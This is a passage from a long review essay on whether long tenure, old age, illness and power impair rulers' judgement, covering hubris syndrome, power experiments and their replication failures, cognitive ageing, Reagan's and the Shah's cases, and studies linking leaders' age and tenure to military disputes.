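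This result counts against the idea that long-serving leaders think in slogans, but someone can give elaborate reasons for a belief he will never give up. A later study of 594 American chief executives, described in The Executive Magazine's *Study of Business Leaders reveals How Performance & Tenure Reshape the CEO Mindset*, found that the longer they served, the less their outlook responded to their companies' performance. They also felt less pressure, because they demanded less of themselves. An experienced executive may be right to ignore one bad quarter, but ignoring five bad years is the failure to learn described in the second claim. The study's summary doesn't distinguish between the two.

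### How far companies resemble states

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, and the share price shows him every day how investors judge his performance. He can't imprison analysts who criticise him. A dictator hears less criticism and has advisers who withhold bad news, so his fixed beliefs may last longer than a chief executive's and do more damage before anyone corrects them.

A dictator can be wrong about the price of wheat for a long time without losing his job, but he may also need to know fewer things that change quickly. Much of his skill is in judging generals, rival families and foreign leaders, some of whom stay in place for decades. In that respect he may be more like the head of a food company than the head of a computer company, because the food business changes more slowly.

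The biggest problem with applying this research to rulers is that the executives studied had much shorter tenures. The New Zealand chief executives had served 5.8 years on average, and half had served four years or less. Chikunda and colleagues put the average in a large American study at 7.3 years. Extending their curve to 44 years, the length of Paul Biya's tenure, would put a company's value far below zero. Business research can suggest what goes wrong in a long tenure, but it can't show how bad a fourth decade in office would be.

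### The winner effect and overconfidence

The third claim, Papaioannou and van Zanden's "winner effect", concerns the leader's personality. The idea comes from research showing that animals that win one fight become more likely to win the next. In experiments, male California mice that had won several staged fights against weaker opponents were more likely to beat a new opponent, and winning raised their testosterone. The psychologist Ian Robertson applied the idea to people in his 2012 book *The Winner Effect* and suggested that success and power change the brain in ways that raise confidence and the appetite for risk.

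Findings in mice may not apply to presidents. In 2017 Shawn Geniole and colleagues combined studies of people and found that testosterone rose more in winners than in losers. The difference was clear in real contests such as sports matches and close to zero in laboratory games. These changes are short-lived, and a dictator who has got rid of his rivals faces few contests he could lose, so it isn't obvious that his testosterone would stay high for thirty years. The animal experiments also measured success in fighting, so they don't show that winners misjudge their chances.

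A ruler can become overconfident without any change in his brain. Suppose 100 rulers each take five big gambles over the years, such as a war or a disputed election. Each gamble has a 70 per cent chance of success, and failure costs the ruler his job. About 17 rulers will still be in office afterwards, every one of them with a perfect record. Suppose also that a ruler begins with no idea of the odds, treats every possible success rate as equally likely, and learns only from his own record. Then:

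estimated chance of success = (successes + 1) ÷ (gambles + 2) = 6 ÷ 7, or about 86 per cent

The survivors have reasoned correctly from their own experience, but all of them are overconfident. They could correct this by studying the 83 rulers who fell, but a ruler may prefer to think that those men were less able than he is. The overconfidence would grow with tenure, because each success gives a ruler another reason to trust his judgment. It is partly a selection effect, since the rulers whose failures taught them that they were fallible have lost office.

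### Hubris syndrome

In 2009, David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power can cause a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. By their account, it appears after a person gains power, is more likely after great success and when the leader faces few constraints, and usually fades after the leader loses office.

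They listed fourteen signs. A leader has the syndrome if he shows at least three, including at least one of the five that don't already belong to a recognised personality disorder:

- He identifies himself so closely with his country or organisation that he treats their interests as the same.
- He speaks of himself in the third person or as "we".
- He is certain that history or God will vindicate him.
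- He is restless, reckless and impulsive.
- He is so sure that a course is morally right that he ignores its practicality, cost or likely results.

Most of the other signs, such as contempt for advice and excessive concern with image, are also signs of narcissistic personality disorder. Owen and Davidson reviewed the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years and judged that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had the syndrome. Several other leaders showed some of the signs, but Owen and Davidson did not diagnose the syndrome where another illness might explain the signs.

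Hubris syndrome isn't an official psychiatric diagnosis, and the evidence for it is weak. Owen and Davidson relied on biographies and public records, and they knew how each career had ended. Blair's confidence about invading Iraq is easier to see as reckless because the war went badly. Owen had also spent years in Parliament opposite Thatcher. In a fairer test, raters who didn't know the outcomes would score leaders year by year, using documents written at the time.

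The list of leaders also offers little evidence that tenure has an effect. Thatcher served for eleven and a half years and Blair for ten, but Chamberlain served for only three. Franklin Roosevelt, the longest-serving American president at twelve years, was not among the five. All five governed democracies, so the study leaves out the rulers with the longest tenures and the fewest constraints.

In 2014, Peter Garrard and colleagues tried a more objective approach by comparing how Thatcher, Blair and John Major spoke when answering questions in Parliament. Major, unlike the other two, had not been diagnosed with hubris syndrome. Blair used words such as "I", "me" and "sure" more often as the years went by, which fits growing self-confidence. But Thatcher and Blair both used "we" more often relative to "I" than Major did throughout their time in office, so at least on that measure, they already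 differed from him when they started.

Overconfidence need not make a leader perform worse. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, combined earlier studies and found that companies with overconfident chief executives tended to do better. But researchers often classify executives as overconfident if they hold on to share options that they could sell at a profit, and some of these executives may simply have known that their companies were doing well. Bold bets are also riskier in government than in business, because citizens have only one government, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies and survive the failure of a few.

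### Experiments on power

Psychologists can avoid the problem of selection by giving power to people at random. In a 1972 experiment by David Kipnis, 28 students acted as managers of a small business and supervised fictitious workers whom they never saw. Half could raise or cut the workers' pay, transfer them or dismiss them, while the rest could only try to persuade them. The students with more power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of the workers' performance, and gave themselves the credit for it. They were also less willing to meet the workers socially.

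Dacher Keltner and two colleagues put such findings into a general theory in 2003. They argued that power gives people more rewards and protects them from punishment, so they pay more attention to what they want and less to the people around them. Keltner often illustrates this with an experiment in which he put one student in each group of three in charge and then brought in a plate of biscuits. The student in charge was more likely to take a second biscuit. He and his co-author never published the study, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

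In 2012, Nathanael Fast and colleagues published the experiments closest to the claim about overconfidence. In some, people wrote about a time they had held power, and in another they took the role of a boss or a subordinate. Those who felt powerful then overestimated the accuracy of their knowledge and lost money betting on it. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent. If that holds for rulers, an adviser might reduce a ruler's overconfidence just by reminding him of his mistakes.

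Several well-known findings in this field have failed to replicate. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from a study of 42 people, that holding an expansive "power pose" for two minutes raised testosterone, lowered a stress hormone and made people take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, participants felt more powerful, but their hormones and risk-taking didn't change. Carney said in 2016 that she no longer believed the effect was real.

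In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. A third of those who had just recalled having power over someone drew it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with about an eighth of those who had recalled someone having power over them. The result became a standard example of how power stops people from seeing another's point of view. A project called Many Labs 3 later repeated one of the experiments from the same paper at twenty universities and found no effect.

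These failures show that writing about power for five minutes, or standing with one's hands on one's hips, has a small or unreliable effect. They don't show that power itself has no effect on people. In a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, leaders decided how much real money to pay themselves and their followers. Some options gave the leader more but left the group as a whole with less. Among 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from.

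Even if every experiment had replicated, they would provide little evidence about long tenure. They compare people who have just received power with people who haven't, so their results imply that a ruler changes in his first week, but don't show whether he is still changing in his tenth year or has got used to the job. The students also knew that their power would end within the hour and that their "subordinates" could walk away. The effect of thirty years in power might be much larger, or hardly any larger.

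### Whether power changes character or reveals it

A common reply to the claim that power changes people is that it only removes their reasons for hiding what they were already like. A politician who needs his colleagues' votes will listen to them politely, whatever he thinks of them, and may stop once he no longer needs the votes. His colleagues will say that power changed him, but he may have despised them all along.

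In 2001, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh tested how a small amount of power affects people. They seated students either in a professor's chair behind the desk or in the visitor's chair, then let them choose which of several exercises to do, leaving the rest for another student. In the professor's chair, students who had earlier shown concern for other people's needs took on more of the work, while those who thought of relationships as an exchange of favours left more of it to the other person. The samples were small, as in many of the studies that later failed to replicate, so this result needs the same caution.

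In a second experiment, with 240 people, Bendahan and colleagues followed leaders' choices over time. Those who had scored well on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the experiment went on. Power seems to have changed these leaders more than it revealed their existing character, although this happened in a game and not in a government.

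It is hard to tell whether power changes a long-serving ruler or only reveals his character, because his constraints weaken gradually as he becomes entrenched. A ruler who had always wanted to silence his critics would do it in stages, as each became safe, so his conduct would get worse over the years even if his character stayed the same. Once nobody can restrain him, his conduct should stabilize if power only reveals character, but it could keep getting worse if power changes him. A few tenures are long enough to test this. Alfredo Stroessner took thirteen years to gain full control of his party's decisions, then ruled Paraguay for another two decades.

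## Old age, illness and judgement

Stroessner was 76 when a coup ended his rule in 1989, so any late change in his conduct could have come from old age rather than from holding power. Psychologists have measured in some detail how age affects thinking, but nearly always in ordinary people. Old rulers rarely take cognitive tests, and many hide their illnesses.

### What normal ageing does to thinking

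Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized abilities, the knowledge and skills they have built up. According to *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* (2025), fluid abilities tend to decline throughout adult life, while crystallized abilities improve for most of it and hold steady in healthy old age. *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* (2026) adds that mental speed declines at a nearly constant rate from early adulthood, but vocabulary grows until people reach their sixties.

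An ageing ruler is therefore likely to have more trouble with an unfamiliar kind of crisis than with a disloyal general, because he has probably dealt with several disloyal generals before.

Early cognitive losses are small. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* (2026) pooled records of 14,389 adults in China, the United States and the Czech Republic, followed for an average of eight years. People aged 31 to 40 at the start lost 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. The decline became much faster after 60.

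Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025), in *Age and cognitive skills*, found a later turning point for the skills that people use at work. They used results from 3,263 German adults aged 16 to 65, who took the same kind of literacy and numeracy tests twice, three and a half years apart. From the changes in each person's scores, they found that literacy rose until 46 and then slipped slightly. Numeracy peaked at 41 and fell more steeply, though not below the level of people in their early twenties. Comparing people of different ages on a single date suggests an earlier decline, starting at around 30.

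Among those with jobs, people who read and calculated more than average showed no decline up to 65, while the skills of the rest began to fall in their mid-thirties. If practice explains the difference, a ruler who reads his own briefing papers may stay sharp for longer. But the result doesn't prove that practice is the cause, because people whose minds are failing may also read less. The result also depends on a statistical correction. Someone who does unusually well on one test has probably been a little lucky and will tend to do worse on the next, and the people who read and calculated more had above-average scores to begin with. Without the correction, they too appear to lose numeracy after 40.

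Averages like these are a poor guide to any one person. *Do common dopaminergic variants modulate processing speed in cognitive aging?* (2026) followed about 1,500 people for twelve years. Their mental speed typically fell by 0.12 standard deviations a year, but at least a quarter of them appeared to get faster. Some of that spread must be noise, since another quarter appeared to lose at least 0.91 standard deviations a year, which would total an impossible eleven over the study. Vocabulary fell faster than speed in this study, contrary to the usual pattern.

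Disease matters more than normal ageing for the oldest rulers. About half of people aged 80 to 89 have dementia or a diagnosed cognitive impairment short of it, according to *The Age of Reason* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2009). The rate may be lower among rulers, because they tend to be well educated and have good doctors, and because someone who is already confused would struggle to win or seize power. But even if the rate were only one in four, a group of ten rulers in their eighties would have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one who was impaired.

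### Experience and wisdom

In many decisions, experience can make up for lost speed, at least for a while. Agarwal and colleagues studied ten kinds of borrowing and found that middle-aged Americans paid lower interest rates and fewer fees than younger or older ones. In the 2007 version of their paper, they put the best age at about 53.

They accept that this figure mixes the effects of age with differences between cohorts, because they compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they aged. Someone who was 75 in the early 2000s was already middle-aged when credit cards became common, and may never have been good with them. The figure also concerns household loans, and a head of government makes few such decisions and has a finance ministry to check them.

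Old people may be better at judging disputes. The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues asked a representative sample of adults to read stories about conflicts between groups and between individuals, then predict what would happen (*Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age*, 2010). Older people were more likely to consider several points of view, allow for compromise and recognise the limits of their knowledge, even though their fluid intelligence was lower. The paper suggests giving older people important roles in legal decisions and in negotiations between groups.

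Later research has narrowed this finding. *Aging and Wisdom* (2012) found the same rise with age among Americans but not among Japanese. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross found no difference between people aged 20 to 40 and people aged 60 to 80 in how wisely they reasoned about personal conflicts. Both groups did better when they thought about somebody else's problem or stepped back from their own. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* (2024) notes that results also vary with the test, as scores on three measures of wisdom peak between about 40 and 60, while scores on others rise steadily with age or dip in the middle.

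An 80-year-old president might mediate very well in a neighbour's civil war but be no wiser than a younger man about his own rivals. This difference matters because much of a dictator's work is dealing with conflicts in which he is involved himself.

### Whether attitudes harden

People can move to the right as they age and remain just as willing to change their minds. According to Chicago Booth, the economist Sam Peltzman found that 34 per cent of 25-year-old Americans called themselves liberal, compared with 25 per cent of 45-year-olds and 20 per cent of 75-year-olds. Across the same ages, the share who called themselves conservative rose from 26 to 36 and then 41 per cent. Peltzman argues that people move right as they age, and that the pattern isn't just due to old people having grown up in a more conservative time.

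The sociologist Nicholas Danigelis and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from American surveys about race, gender, religion and other issues. They found that on some questions older people's attitudes had shifted in a liberal direction faster than younger people's, according to Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*. Danigelis thinks this happened, at least on race, because older people had started with more negative views and so had more room to change.

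A comparison between generations can hide such a change. Suppose a man born in 1940 scores 70 on a scale of conservatism at age 30 and 55 at age 60, while a man born in 1970 scores 45 at age 30. The older man has become 15 points less conservative over his life. But a survey taken in 2000 would show him 10 points more conservative than the younger man, and a careless reader would conclude that age had made him so.

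Peltzman and Danigelis may both be right, because they measured different things. People probably call themselves conservative by comparison with those around them. A woman whose views on race have softened since 1970 may therefore call herself more conservative than she did then, if views in the country have softened more than hers. Studies that follow the same people over decades suggest that most keep much the same politics throughout adult life, and that those who change are more likely to move right than left.

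There is better evidence that people become less interested in new things as they age. In 2006 Brent Roberts and colleagues combined longitudinal studies of personality and found that openness to experience rises in adolescence and falls in old age. But a person with little interest in new things may still give up a failed policy, and personality questionnaires don't test that. None of this work followed people with power over others.

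### How often leaders are ill, and who knows

In 2006, Jonathan Davidson, who later proposed hubris syndrome with David Owen, and two other psychiatrists reviewed biographies of the first 37 American presidents. They judged that 49 per cent had suffered from a mental illness at some point in their lives and 27 per cent while in office, according to the BBC's *The mental rigours of being US president*. Depression was the most common. Marvin Swartz, one of the three, said in the Duke Chronicle's *Duke psychiatrists warn against speculating on Trump's mental fitness for office* (2018) that these rates were about the same as the general public's, and that plenty of people with a mental illness are fit to do their jobs. Diagnosing the dead from biographies is difficult, and most of these illnesses have little to do with old age.

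Serious physical illness is harder to count. According to Good Authority, 79 autocrats died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They had been in power for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for autocrats who left in other ways. Many of the 79 must have governed while ill, but nobody knows for how long or how badly the illness affected them.

Leaders and their staffs lie about the leaders' health. *Hidden Illness in the White House* describes how Franklin Roosevelt's circle concealed the severity of his illness at the time of the Yalta negotiations in 1945, and how Kennedy hid his Addison's disease, a dangerous failure of the adrenal glands. François Mitterrand kept his cancer secret for eleven years as president of France. According to Medical News Today, Owen argues that such secrecy also leads to worse medical treatment for leaders. He wanted independent doctors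 to examine candidates before they ran for office, which could work in a country with elections, but no doctor in Equatorial Guinea is in a position to declare Obiang unfit.

The people around a sick ruler often have as much reason as he does to hide his illness. In their 1993 book, the psychiatrist Post and the political scientist Robins describe a "captive king" and his captive court. When the succession is unsettled, the ruler's advisers may lose everything when he goes, so they keep him in office. He depends on them in turn, because they control who sees him and can hide his condition.

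Leaders with chronic illnesses run a higher risk of overthrow, especially in autocracies, so a dictator may need to hide an illness to survive. The most dangerous cases are therefore the most likely to stay hidden, and any list of sick rulers is likely to include too many US presidents and too few dictators.

Serious illness doesn't always make a leader worse at the job. In a book on presidential illness, the political scientist McDermott says she thinks it affected the decisions of Woodrow Wilson, Roosevelt, Kennedy and Nixon. Wilson had a stroke in October 1919, during the Senate's fight over the League of Nations. McDermott points out in UC Santa Barbara's *New book UCSB scholar examines presidential illness and decision making* that he had agreed to compromises over the League before the stroke. But Lerner, in *Five Myths on Presidential Health*, sees no clear relationship between presidents'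 health and their performance. Eisenhower had a heart attack and a bowel obstruction in office, and historians generally think well of him.

### Reagan's press conferences

Ronald Reagan announced in 1994, five years after leaving office, that he had Alzheimer's disease. People have argued ever since about whether it affected him as president. Berisha, Wang and colleagues (2015) looked for signs of the disease in his unscripted speech, because people who are developing Alzheimer's tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more vague words.

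Researchers compared transcripts of press conferences by Reagan and by his successor, George H. W. Bush, who had no known diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. They removed the opening statements and the reporters' questions, and analysed 1,400 words of answers from each conference. They counted the different words, fillers such as "well" and "um", and vague nouns such as "something", then tested whether these counts changed from the earliest conference to the latest. Reagan used fewer different words and more fillers and vague nouns over time, while Bush's counts showed no trend.

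Coutanche and Paulus (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Popular Press Claims Regarding Linguistic Change*, later applied almost the same method to 1,000 words from each of 48 of Donald Trump's Fox News interviews from 2011 to 2017.

| Speaker | Age at first transcript | Correlation of fillers and vague nouns with time | Number of different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 69 | 0.36 | Fell |
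| Bush | 64 | 0.05 | No trend |
| Trump | 64 | 0.41 | No trend |

A correlation of 0.36 means that the passage of time accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation between Reagan's conferences, so the trend is present but weak. Trump's correlation is about as high, and his use of fillers was already rising before he ran for president. Coutanche and Paulus warn against drawing medical conclusions from these trends, because nobody has validated the counts as measures of mental ability. Ordinary ageing can produce the same change.

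Bush is also a weak comparison. He was younger when he left office than Reagan was on his first day, so the study never compares the two men at the same age. The Language Log discussion *Early Alzheimer's signs in Reagan's speech* raised this point and added that Bush gave about twice as many press conferences in half the time, which makes his lack of a trend more reliable than Reagan's decline. Official transcripts also tend to omit some hesitations. Labroots (2015) mentions two other possible causes of Reagan's decline, his injuries in the 1981 shooting and a deliberate choice to speak more simply.

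Beckmann (2024) found a more mundane explanation for part of the result. Over Reagan's eight years, reporters asked more and more follow-up questions. Someone who answers three questions in a row about the same arms treaty will repeat himself more than someone who answers one each on arms, taxes and farming. When Beckmann held the number and type of questions constant, Reagan's rate of different words stayed level throughout his presidency.

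I would be wrong to call the matter closed on that basis alone.

Beckmann's reanalysis concerns the number of different words, so the rise in fillers and vague nouns may still need another explanation. *The Reagan diaries reconsidered* finds shorter entries and signs of word-finding trouble in Reagan's second term, though its author knew the diagnosis when reading the diaries. Even a real decline in his speech wouldn't show that his decisions got worse, as Berisha's own university said in the ASU News article *Reagan speech helps ASU researchers unlock possible early signs of Alzheimer's*.

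### The Shah's cancer and the Iranian revolution

The last Shah of Iran is a better case for studying decisions, because he had few constraints and was ill during the crisis that ended his rule. In 1978 he was 58, had reigned for 37 years and was secretly dying of cancer. As protests and strikes spread, he wavered between letting the opposition into politics and crushing it, and did neither.

Freedman (2011), in *Mental states and political decisions*, thinks the Shah's cancer probably made him anxious about his legacy, so he held back from violence that might have led to civil war. It probably also made him vacillate as the crisis peaked, which confused his supporters and the American and British governments. A healthy Shah might have dealt with the revolt far more effectively.

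Freedman also gives reasons to doubt that better health would have saved the Shah. He may have had no good options left by 1978, and his difficulties came from years of poor decisions, many of them made while he was well. In 1953, when he was 33 and healthy, he had also hesitated for weeks before agreeing to dismiss his prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and had fled the country when the first attempt failed. His indecision in 1978 therefore seems at least partly a matter of temperament.

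His restraint is easier to attribute to the illness, but it needn't have been a failure of judgement. A dying king who hopes to leave the throne to his son has a good reason not to start a civil war. If the Shah reasoned this way, the cancer changed his aims and the time he had to achieve them, but didn't impair his mind. It also changed his conduct in the opposite direction from Olson's theory, in which a ruler near the end takes what he can. Illness most likely made the Shah gentler and perhaps slower, but he would probably have been in serious trouble without it.

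Freedman applies the same test to Kennedy, who was in pain and taking a dangerous mixture of medicines for much of his presidency. Some writers blame his health for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and credit better treatment for his handling of the missile crisis in 1962. Freedman prefers a simpler explanation, that Kennedy trusted the CIA and the military too readily in 1961 and learned from the experience.

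### Ordinary people and rulers

The findings on mental speed, numeracy, borrowing, wisdom and political attitudes come from studies of ordinary people. The findings on concealment, the presidents' psychiatric histories, Reagan's speech and the Shah concern leaders, but rest on biographies, transcripts and single cases. Studies of many rulers measure what the rulers did, not how well they were thinking. These include Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's study of growth under ageing dictators and the research on leaders' age and military conflict.

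Figures for ordinary people may make old rulers look either worse or better than they are. Rulers are a select group who use their minds a lot, and staff can make up for a slow memory. But the German tests stopped at 65, an age Biya passed in 1998. A manager will also notice when a clerk's judgement fails, while a dictator's staff may have every reason to keep quiet.

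## Age, tenure and the use of military force

Heads of government often decide personally whether to use force against another country, so any effect of age or tenure should be easier to see there than in economic growth. The best-known study of age and the use of force found older leaders to be less peaceful than younger ones. There is some biological reason to expect the opposite, because aggression tends to decline through adult life, especially in men.

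### Older leaders and armed disputes

*Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) tested whether a leader's age predicted militarized disputes, using data on more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. In a militarized dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, which can mean anything from seizing a fishing boat to full-scale war. In general, older leaders were more likely to start disputes and to escalate them.

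A ruler's age mattered most to the risk of conflict in intermediate regimes, which are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic, and less in democracies. In personalist regimes the relationship reversed, and the risk fell with the ruler's age compared with other regimes.

Horowitz and Stam returned to the subject with Cali Ellis in *Why Leaders Fight*, a 2015 book covering more than 2,400 leaders. The book again lists older age among the traits that raise the risk of war, according to the War on the Rocks review *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*.

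Age seems to have a modest general effect on the use of force. In regressions on leaders who governed between 1875 and 2001, the average chance of starting a dispute in a given year was about 12 per cent, rising to about 14.5 per cent for a leader twenty years older. The increase was only weakly significant. Age had no detectable effect on starting full-scale wars, though wars are rare enough that a small effect could go unnoticed.

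### When the older candidate narrowly wins

*Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2023) used regression discontinuity to study close national elections in which the two leading candidates were at least ten years apart in age. Countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate barely won than when the younger one did.

Bertoli and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons confused the effect of having an older leader with the reasons countries choose one. Suppose half of all countries have a hostile neighbour, and that these countries are in conflict in 25 per cent of years under a younger leader and 20 per cent under an older one. Suppose the figures for the other half, the safe countries, are 5 and 4 per cent, so that an older leader lowers the risk by a fifth in both groups. If 80 per cent of threatened countries but only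 20 per cent of safe ones choose an older leader, older leaders will be in conflict in about 17 per cent of years and younger leaders in 9 per cent.

Voters may well prefer older leaders when they fear war. Magni Berton and Panel cite a 2012 experiment by Brian Spisak in which people preferred older-looking leaders in wartime. A researcher can control for hostile neighbours, but voters' worry about a war that hasn't started is much harder to measure. In very close elections, though, threatened countries should be about as likely to elect the younger candidate as the older one.

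Regime type explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies. The sample of close elections leaves out personalist regimes and most intermediate ones, where Horowitz and colleagues found the largest effect of age. But their study also found that risk rose with age in democracies, so the findings directly conflict there.

The studies also measure slightly different things, since close elections show the effect of electing an older person rather than the effect of growing older in office. The older candidate could become more willing to fight as he ages and still be more peaceful than his rival would have been. "Older" here means older than the opponent, so a candidate of 52 counts as older when running against someone of 40, while a candidate of 60 counts as younger when running against someone of 75.

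Candidates in close races may be unusual too. Someone who nearly ties a much more experienced opponent may be exceptionally bold, and boldness could lead to conflict later. None of this matters much to a voter who wants to know what will follow if the older candidate wins, and for that purpose the close elections are the better evidence. Close national elections with such a large age gap are also uncommon, so the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size.

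### Why a secure autocrat can afford a war

In *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025) ask how tenure affects the use of force. They extend the model of Melnick and colleagues, in which a leader's supporters become more loyal as he finishes replacing the ones he dislikes.

In the extended model, a leader sometimes has an opportunity to enter a dispute with another country. If he takes it, he divides his budget among public goods, private goods and the dispute. His supporters then decide whether to keep him, based on how the dispute went and everything else he has done.

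A dispute makes a leader's record more variable. Menachem Begin ordered an air strike on an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before Israel's June 1981 election, and his party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its nearest rival. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the 1956 Suez invasion went wrong. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power after losing the war over Kuwait, because his core supporters remained loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed.

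How much this variability matters depends on the leader's cushion, meaning how far his expected record lies above the point at which his supporters would abandon him. Let *k* be the cushion, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary ups and downs of politics. Suppose a dispute is neutral for his supporters on average but adds as much uncertainty as everything else combined. Then, with Φ(*x*) as the share of a normal bell curve below *x*:

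risk of losing office without a dispute = Φ(−*k*)

risk of losing office with a dispute = Φ(−*k* ÷ √2)

| Leader's cushion | Risk without a dispute | Risk with a dispute | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 76% | −8 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 36% | +5 |
| 1 | 16% | 24% | +8 |
| 2 | 2% | 8% | +6 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | +1.6 |

The leader fights if the dispute is worth more to him personally than the extra risk to his job. If he values office at 100 and the dispute at 5, he will fight with a cushion of 3 but not with a cushion of 1 or 2. A leader in the top row is likely to lose office anyway, and fighting improves his chances of keeping it. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

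An autocrat's cushion grows over the years as his supporters become more certain of receiving private goods. A democratic leader has too many supporters to reward with private goods, so his cushion hardly grows. The model therefore predicts that autocrats will start disputes more often the longer they rule, while democrats will start them at a fairly constant rate.

In the table, however, the extra risk from a dispute increases as the cushion grows from 0.5 to 1. An autocrat who took power with very weak support could therefore become more cautious for a while before becoming bolder.

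The model also predicts that an established autocrat will put less effort into the disputes he enters, because the same money buys more loyalty when he spends it on his supporters. This should make him a more attractive target for foreign rivals. Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested whether long-serving autocrats become targets more often, but they did not test the prediction about effort.

### Disputes over the first ten years and after

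They used monthly data on leaders in 178 countries between 1840 and 2014, and counted every country below a fairly high threshold of democracy as an autocracy. New leaders of both kinds started disputes at similar rates. The estimates imply these changes in the odds over a leader's first ten years:

| Type of dispute | Autocrats | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's country starts a dispute | +43% | −26% |
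| Leader's country starts a dispute that turns violent | +68% | −43% |
| Leader's country is the target | +1% | −7% |
| Leader's country is the target of a violent dispute | −5% | −21% |

The increase among autocrats fits the model, but the predicted increase in attacks on long-serving autocrats doesn't appear. Valenzuela Correa and Smith reasonably expected weaker results for targets, since leaders have less control over what other countries do.

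The decline among democratic leaders was larger than the model predicts, possibly because leaders deal first with the foreign quarrels they care about most and then have fewer left to pursue. But the decline is not very robust. With country and year fixed effects, a democratic leader is about as likely to start a dispute after ten years in office as at the beginning, though violent disputes still become somewhat rarer. In data on 105 democracies since 1945, the time until the next election had no robust effect either.

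The increase among autocrats remains when fixed effects are included. After ten years in office, their monthly risk is about 0.3 percentage points higher, which is a fair amount when the risk is only around 1 per cent. Regressions that pool all leaders can miss this increase, because the risk may move in opposite directions for autocrats and democrats. The regressions on leaders from 1875 to 2001 showed no relationship between time in office and starting disputes.

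The increase also doesn't seem to last. The published graphs stop at year ten, but the estimates behind them imply that an autocrat's risk peaks between his eighth and eleventh years, returns to its starting level between years 18 and 24, and then falls below it. The model doesn't predict this decline, because in the model supporters only become more loyal with time. The pattern better fits a 2020 study by Daehee Bak, who divides an autocrat's rule into an early struggle for power, a period of consolidation and a decline, and argues that conflict is most likely in the middle period.

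The later fall is uncertain because few autocrats last that long, and the shape of the fitted curve strongly influences the results at its far end. If the fall is real, age could be part of the reason, since the regressions leave out the leader's age and an autocrat in his twenty-fifth year in power is usually old. Horowitz and colleagues found that older rulers in personalist regimes were relatively less likely to fight.

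The early increase could partly be a selection effect. The regressions have no leader fixed effects, so they compare autocrats in their tenth year with a larger group in their first year, many of whom soon lost power. Those who lasted may have been secure enough to start conflicts from the beginning.

### Why rivals test new leaders

Other researchers think new leaders are the dangerous ones, because foreign rivals don't yet know how they will respond to pressure. Cathy Wu and Scott Wolford argued that a change of leader creates this information problem, and they later developed the argument with Amanda Licht into a theory of the "turnover trap".

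A rival government makes demands on a new leader to find out whether he will give in. If he does, it learns that it can demand more. The new leader knows this, so he resists harder than an experienced leader who is equally willing to go to war. Both sides would prefer to avoid a war, but each has a reason to take risks that could start one. Licht and Allen explain new leaders' harsh repression in a similar way, with domestic opponents in place of foreign rivals.

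Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, tested the theory on disputes between rival states from 1918 to 2007. Disputes became less likely to escalate as a leader's tenure grew, but only for democratic leaders who did not share their predecessor's supporters and autocrats who had inherited their predecessor's coalition.

Foreign rivals are more likely to test a new democratic leader if he comes from the opposition, but a new autocrat if he inherits the regime. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* explains the difference by what rivals know about a leader and how long they expect him to stay. A democratic leader from the same party as his predecessor has to please the same voters, so rivals think they know what he will do. They know much less about a leader from the opposition, who is also likely to serve a full term, so testing him is worthwhile. An autocrat who has just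 seized power is busy with enemies at home and may not last, so testing him could be a waste of effort. Rivals have more reason to test one who inherits a secure regime, because he is likely to stay and is freer than an elected successor to depart from his predecessor's policies.

The examples are less convincing than the reasoning. Bashar al-Assad, who inherited Syria from his father in 2000, later proved willing to go to war, but Syria's civil war began in his eleventh year in power. Another example is the exchange of threats between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2017. Trump fits well because he was new to office and came from the opposition, but Kim had already ruled North Korea for about five years.

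Valenzuela Correa and Smith also cite a 2001 study by Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco, who argue that inexperienced leaders attract more challenges. In their account, a new leader finds it politically damaging to resist and tends to make concessions, so rivals target him. Democracies change leaders often and therefore attract more challenges. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, expect a new leader to resist too much, but in both accounts rivals take advantage of his inexperience.

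The table above gives little support to the idea that leaders are challenged much less often as they gain experience. The odds of being a target fell by only 7 per cent over ten years for democrats and didn't fall at all for autocrats. This isn't a direct test of the turnover trap, which is about whether disputes between rivals escalate, not how often they begin. A long-serving autocrat could start more disputes while each one became less likely to escalate.

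The results for violent disputes are harder to reconcile. Autocrats started disputes more often the longer they held power, and violent disputes increased by a larger proportion than disputes overall, so the disputes they started apparently became more likely to turn violent. The increase may come mostly from autocrats who seized power and spent their first years dealing with enemies at home, a group for which Wu and colleagues found no decline in escalation.

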